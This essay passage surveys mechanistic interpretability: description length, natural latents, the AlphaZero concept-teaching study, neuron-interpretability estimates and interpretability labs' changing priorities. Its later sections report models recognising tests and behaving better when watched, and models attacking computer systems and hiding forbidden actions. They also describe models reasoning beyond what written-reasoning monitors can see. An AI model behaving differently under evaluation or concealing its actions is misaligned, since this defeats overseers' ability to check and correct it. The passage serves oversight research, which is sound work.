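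Skill at finding patterns helps when a pattern exists and nobody has noticed it. The explanation for the neurons' shifts in the clock-addition network was always in the weights, but researchers found it only when they thought of the neurons as approximating an integral. A more skilled observer might find a similar explanation for the 11 unexplained neurons in the network with 432 weights, if one exists.

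### Room for the description

Any description a physical observer holds must fit in its memory. A memory of S bits has 2^S possible states, and each state can represent at most one exact description. If there are more than 2^S networks to tell apart, the observer must treat some of them as the same, however intelligent it is.

People may be limited by how fast they can take in a model's content before they are limited by how much they can store. By the earlier estimate, the language model with 70 billion weights has room for at least 17.5 gigabytes of content. Lillicrap and Kording cite research that puts what a person stores about their language at about 1.5 megabytes. But they also suggest that people know some 30,000 categories of object, and possibly megabytes about each. At one megabyte each, that is 30 gigabytes, so a brain might have enough room for the model's content. But at 250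 words a minute, reading 17.5 gigabytes of plain text would take about 22 years without a break. Reading the model's content as plain text would take even longer, because plain text is much less compact than the estimate assumes.

The storage limit applies only to what an observer holds, so an observer can still consult a description too large for it to hold. To answer a question about one output, it needs room only for the parts of the description relevant to that question, and can leave the rest on a disk.

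### What the observer already knows

Description length so far has mostly meant the length of a description for someone who starts with nothing but a programming language. A real observer starts with a great deal more. If f is the function that a network computes and y is everything the observer knows, the *conditional description length* is

K(f | y) = the smallest number of bits in any program that computes f when it can also read y

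Suppose a network stores the birth dates of a million people and nothing else. As in the experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, each date is one of 67,200 possibilities (200 years of 12 months with 28 days each). If the dates have no pattern, each one takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. The length of the shortest description depends heavily on what the observer already has.

| What the observer already has | Bits still needed |
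|---|---|
| the names | 16 million |
| the names and years of birth | 8.4 million |
| a register that agrees with the network on 99% of the dates | 241,000 |
| a register that agrees with the network on every date | perhaps 1,000 |

In the third row, about 81,000 bits identify the 10,000 people for whom the register and the network disagree, and another 160,000 give the network's dates for them. In the last row, the description is a small program that looks up the name in the register.

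Intelligence does not change any of these figures. An observer with only the names needs 16 million bits, and one with the right register needs almost none. Some of the length that looks like a permanent property of the network therefore disappears for an observer with more knowledge. The storage limit still holds because the register contains the 16 million bits, but the observer may already have had the register for some other purpose.

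This matters for language models because many of the arbitrary facts they store are about the public world. Someone who already knows when a minor museum opened doesn't have to learn the date from the model's weights. The observer still has to learn which facts the model stored and which it got wrong. All 241,000 bits in the third row record disagreements, so an encyclopaedia would be of little help in predicting a model's mistakes.

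Knowledge can also save time without saving any bits. A theorem that follows from axioms the observer already has adds almost nothing to y, because the unlimited observer could derive it. A feasible observer might need centuries to do so, and finding the theorem in a book would save that time. The researchers who explained the clock-addition network, for example, could use known trigonometry instead of having to discover it.

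A small K(f | y) also does not guarantee understanding. For example, the training recipe is a short description of the network for anyone who already has the data, but it does not explain the network's answers.

### Whether concepts belong to the network or the observer

Concepts are harder to attribute to the observer than memory or speed are, because the system itself may make some concepts more useful than others. The online essay *Deep neural networks are not opaque* compares a network's weights with the positions and speeds of the molecules in a gas. People understand a gas through a simple law relating its temperature, pressure and volume.

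The essay describes a textbook in which Roberts, Yaida and Hanin look for similar quantities in neural networks. They consider all the networks that training could produce from different random starting weights, and calculate how the outputs vary. They start with infinitely wide layers and then correct for finite width. The resulting theory shows, for example, how to set the learning rate in each layer, and predicts that networks about as deep as they are wide will behave chaotically.

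One reader objected that a theory of what all networks have in common addresses a different kind of opacity. If a language model states that Geneva is the capital of Switzerland, the theory doesn't show whether the model has stored the wrong answer or is withholding the right one. The essay's author conceded that the reader might be right. Like the training recipe, such a theory leaves out whatever distinguishes one network from another.

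Lillicrap and Kording reject the comparison because brain cells are not interchangeable, but they expect compact models to work where the relevant part of the world is simple, as with the reflex that turns the eyes to compensate for head movements. They think it is presumably hopeless to communicate a working model for recognising objects.

A system can have a good summary even if its parts are not interchangeable. Astronomers can predict Jupiter's orbit from a few numbers, although no two of its storms are alike, because the storms don't affect the orbit. The researcher John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that the world contains many such summaries, and that very different observers will therefore arrive at much the same concepts.

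A theorem by Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, shows when this must happen. Two observers make the same predictions about some data but explain the data with different hidden quantities, called latents. In the simplest case the data have two parts, X and Y. A quantity L is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- for anyone who knows L, X gives no further information about Y
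- one can work out L from X alone, and also from Y alone.

The bias of a coin is a good example. Let X and Y be separate sets of 10,000 tosses of the coin. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing about Y from X, and either set of tosses reveals the bias to within about half a percentage point.

Now suppose the other observer has a latent M, which may look nothing like L but also meets the first condition. Once M is known, X gives no further information about Y. But L is a function of X and also a function of Y, so once M is known, L gives no further information about itself. This is possible only if L is a function of M. The other observer's concepts therefore determine the coin's bias, even if that observer has never thought about it.

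Wentworth and Lorell prove that the result still holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately, as they do for the coin. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions guarantee a translation. So, in a precise sense, some concepts come from the data and not from the observer.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that people can translate a network's concepts into their own. It assumes that both observers make the same predictions, but people are often interested in a network because it predicts better than they do. It also proves only that a translation exists, and finding or computing it could take longer than any feasible observer has.

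### Explanatory optimism

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on a further assumption, the *principle of explanatory optimism*, which holds that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They distinguish a strong form of this principle from a weak one, and argue that the field needs only the weak one. The field can therefore succeed even if some things are beyond human understanding.

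Their case begins with compression. An equation and the starting conditions can reproduce a very long list of a pendulum's positions. A network that does well on unfamiliar inputs must have picked up regularities like this from its training data, so it contains structure that an explanation could describe. They accept that networks may also memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty shortcuts.

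This is a good reason to expect structure in a network, but a weaker reason to expect that people can understand it. AlphaZero generalises very well, but its short training recipe explains none of its moves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that not every compression is an explanation. They define explanations as the compressions that help someone to understand, which makes the observer part of the definition.

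Gauderis and colleagues divide description length into two parts, the explanation and its corrections. One can measure the corrections by comparing the explanation with the network, but the length of the explanation depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and computing power. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls the choice of a suitable simplicity measure an open question. Conditional description length is an obvious candidate because it accounts for what the interpreter knows, but it ignores the time needed to unpack a short explanation.

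### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

A network might also have concepts that people lack but could acquire. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* describes an attempt to find such concepts in AlphaZero and teach them to chess grandmasters.

The researchers represented each concept as a direction in the space of the network's activations. They chose each direction by minimising the sum of the absolute values of its entries, subject to constraints that define the concept. This favours directions with few non-zero entries. Some concepts applied to a sequence of moves, so the method also used AlphaZero's search.

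The researchers then removed familiar candidate concepts by comparing the network's activations on AlphaZero's games with those on human games and keeping only directions that contained something specific to AlphaZero's games. They also discarded concepts that they could not teach to another AI system with no prior knowledge of them. For each remaining concept, they collected chess positions that illustrated it.

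Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to solve chess positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then took another test. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves the second time. In one position, most players would capture a piece on the kingside with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps its advantage. The researchers suspect that strong players have fixed habits about which ideas apply in which positions, and that AlphaZero combines many of the same ideas more freely.

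The scores alone are not strong evidence, because with only four players, all would improve one time in 16 if each had an even chance of improving by luck. The grandmasters' comments add some support because they showed an understanding of AlphaZero's plans. The result suggests that AlphaZero's play is obscure at least partly because observers lack certain concepts, and that they can learn these concepts through study.

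The AlphaZero study does not show how much of the network's play people could learn in this way, because the researchers selected concepts that were easy to teach. They also searched only for concepts that correspond to a single direction. A grandmaster who finds the queen retreat has learned what the network would play, but not necessarily how it computes the move. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call an explanation faithful only if its intermediate steps also matched the network's activations at each layer.

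### The interpreters of 2023 and 2026

The clearest sign that observers have improved is that they can interpret far more of a network's neurons. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe neurons in the much older GPT-2 and found about 1.7% interpretable by its most generous measure. In 2026, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function. If nothing but the observers had changed, most of the neurons' opacity would have been due to the observers.

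But the networks changed as well. A change in architecture alone made the last layer of InceptionV1 legible. GPT-2 and Qwen3-32B also differ in architecture, size and training, and any of these differences could make their neurons easier or harder to read.

The standards differ too. OpenAI's project scored a description by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. The nearest equivalent from 2026, a test by Tigges and colleagues, covered only strong activations. Counting poles instead of neurons also makes success easier, because a neuron with one job at each pole counts as two successes rather than one neuron with two jobs. Cammarata reports that about 97% of cases in small samples are not arbitrary mixtures, considering only strong activations. That figure changes with the definition, even for the same network and observer.

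Other evidence better isolates the observer's contribution. The "John" neuron did not change between its earlier automated description and the better one by Shone and Dunlap, who looked at its output as well as its input. Researchers could find out how much of the overall improvement comes from better observation by applying the methods of 2026 to GPT-2, whose weights are public, and scoring the results by the standard of 2023.

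One new method gives the observer a different advantage by letting it share the network's own knowledge. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the language model under study to turn an activation into text, and a second copy to turn the text back into the activation. Both copies begin with all the facts and associations of the original, so a few sentences may be enough to specify an activation that would take thousands of numbers to write out. In terms of conditional description length, the information y that the observer already has includes the model itself.

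The texts became more informative during training in all three models tested. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the researchers used them to find cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. They confirmed such findings with independent methods, which was sensible because training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activation, not a true or readable description. Two copies of a model could in principle come to use words in a way that allows accurate reconstruction but misleads people. The method also doesn't show how the network computed an activation, only what the activation contains.

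### Two laboratories change their priorities

Despite better tools, two leading interpretability teams no longer treat a complete account of a network as their main goal. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from complete reverse-engineering to problems with more immediate uses. The team was disappointed by progress on reverse-engineering and cited superposition, the persistent error of sparse autoencoders, and networks' ability to compensate for disabled parts. It also noted that recent models use tools and write long chains of reasoning, which makes the algorithm that needs explaining much more complicated. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values results within two to five.

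It also argued that partial understanding is often enough. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with this recognition, without needing a full account of how the model recognises a test. When they subtracted the direction from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

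A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed direction partly because fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was turning out to be tractable. The work is also urgent, because models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become a less reliable way to catch such problems.

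Both decisions are about where to focus over the next few years, and they would make sense even if complete understanding were possible in thirty years. Google DeepMind says it cannot rule out success at more ambitious goals, given time and investment.

The sooner one would have expected researchers to find a complete account, the more their failure so far suggests that it is beyond human reach. Suppose someone initially gives a 50% chance that such an account is within reach. If researchers would have had only a 20% chance of finding a reachable account by now, their failure should lower that estimate to 44%. If they would have had a 90% chance, it should fall to 9%. Detailed work on how large language models work internally is only a few years old, so the 20% figure seems closer to the truth.

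One reason for pessimism on Google DeepMind's 2025 list, superposition, has also weakened. Within a year, the new neuron studies gave grounds to doubt that it tangles MLP neurons as badly as people had thought. Lillicrap and Kording point out that many seemingly impossible things have turned out to be possible, citing an article on how scientists solved the mystery of insect flight. But they also suggest looking for a way to prove that nobody can meaningfully understand a network trained on complex tasks.

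Future observers, however, will be studying newer networks than those of 2026. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An observer who relies on written reasoning will therefore miss more of what the model does, and an observer who reads activations will have more to explain.
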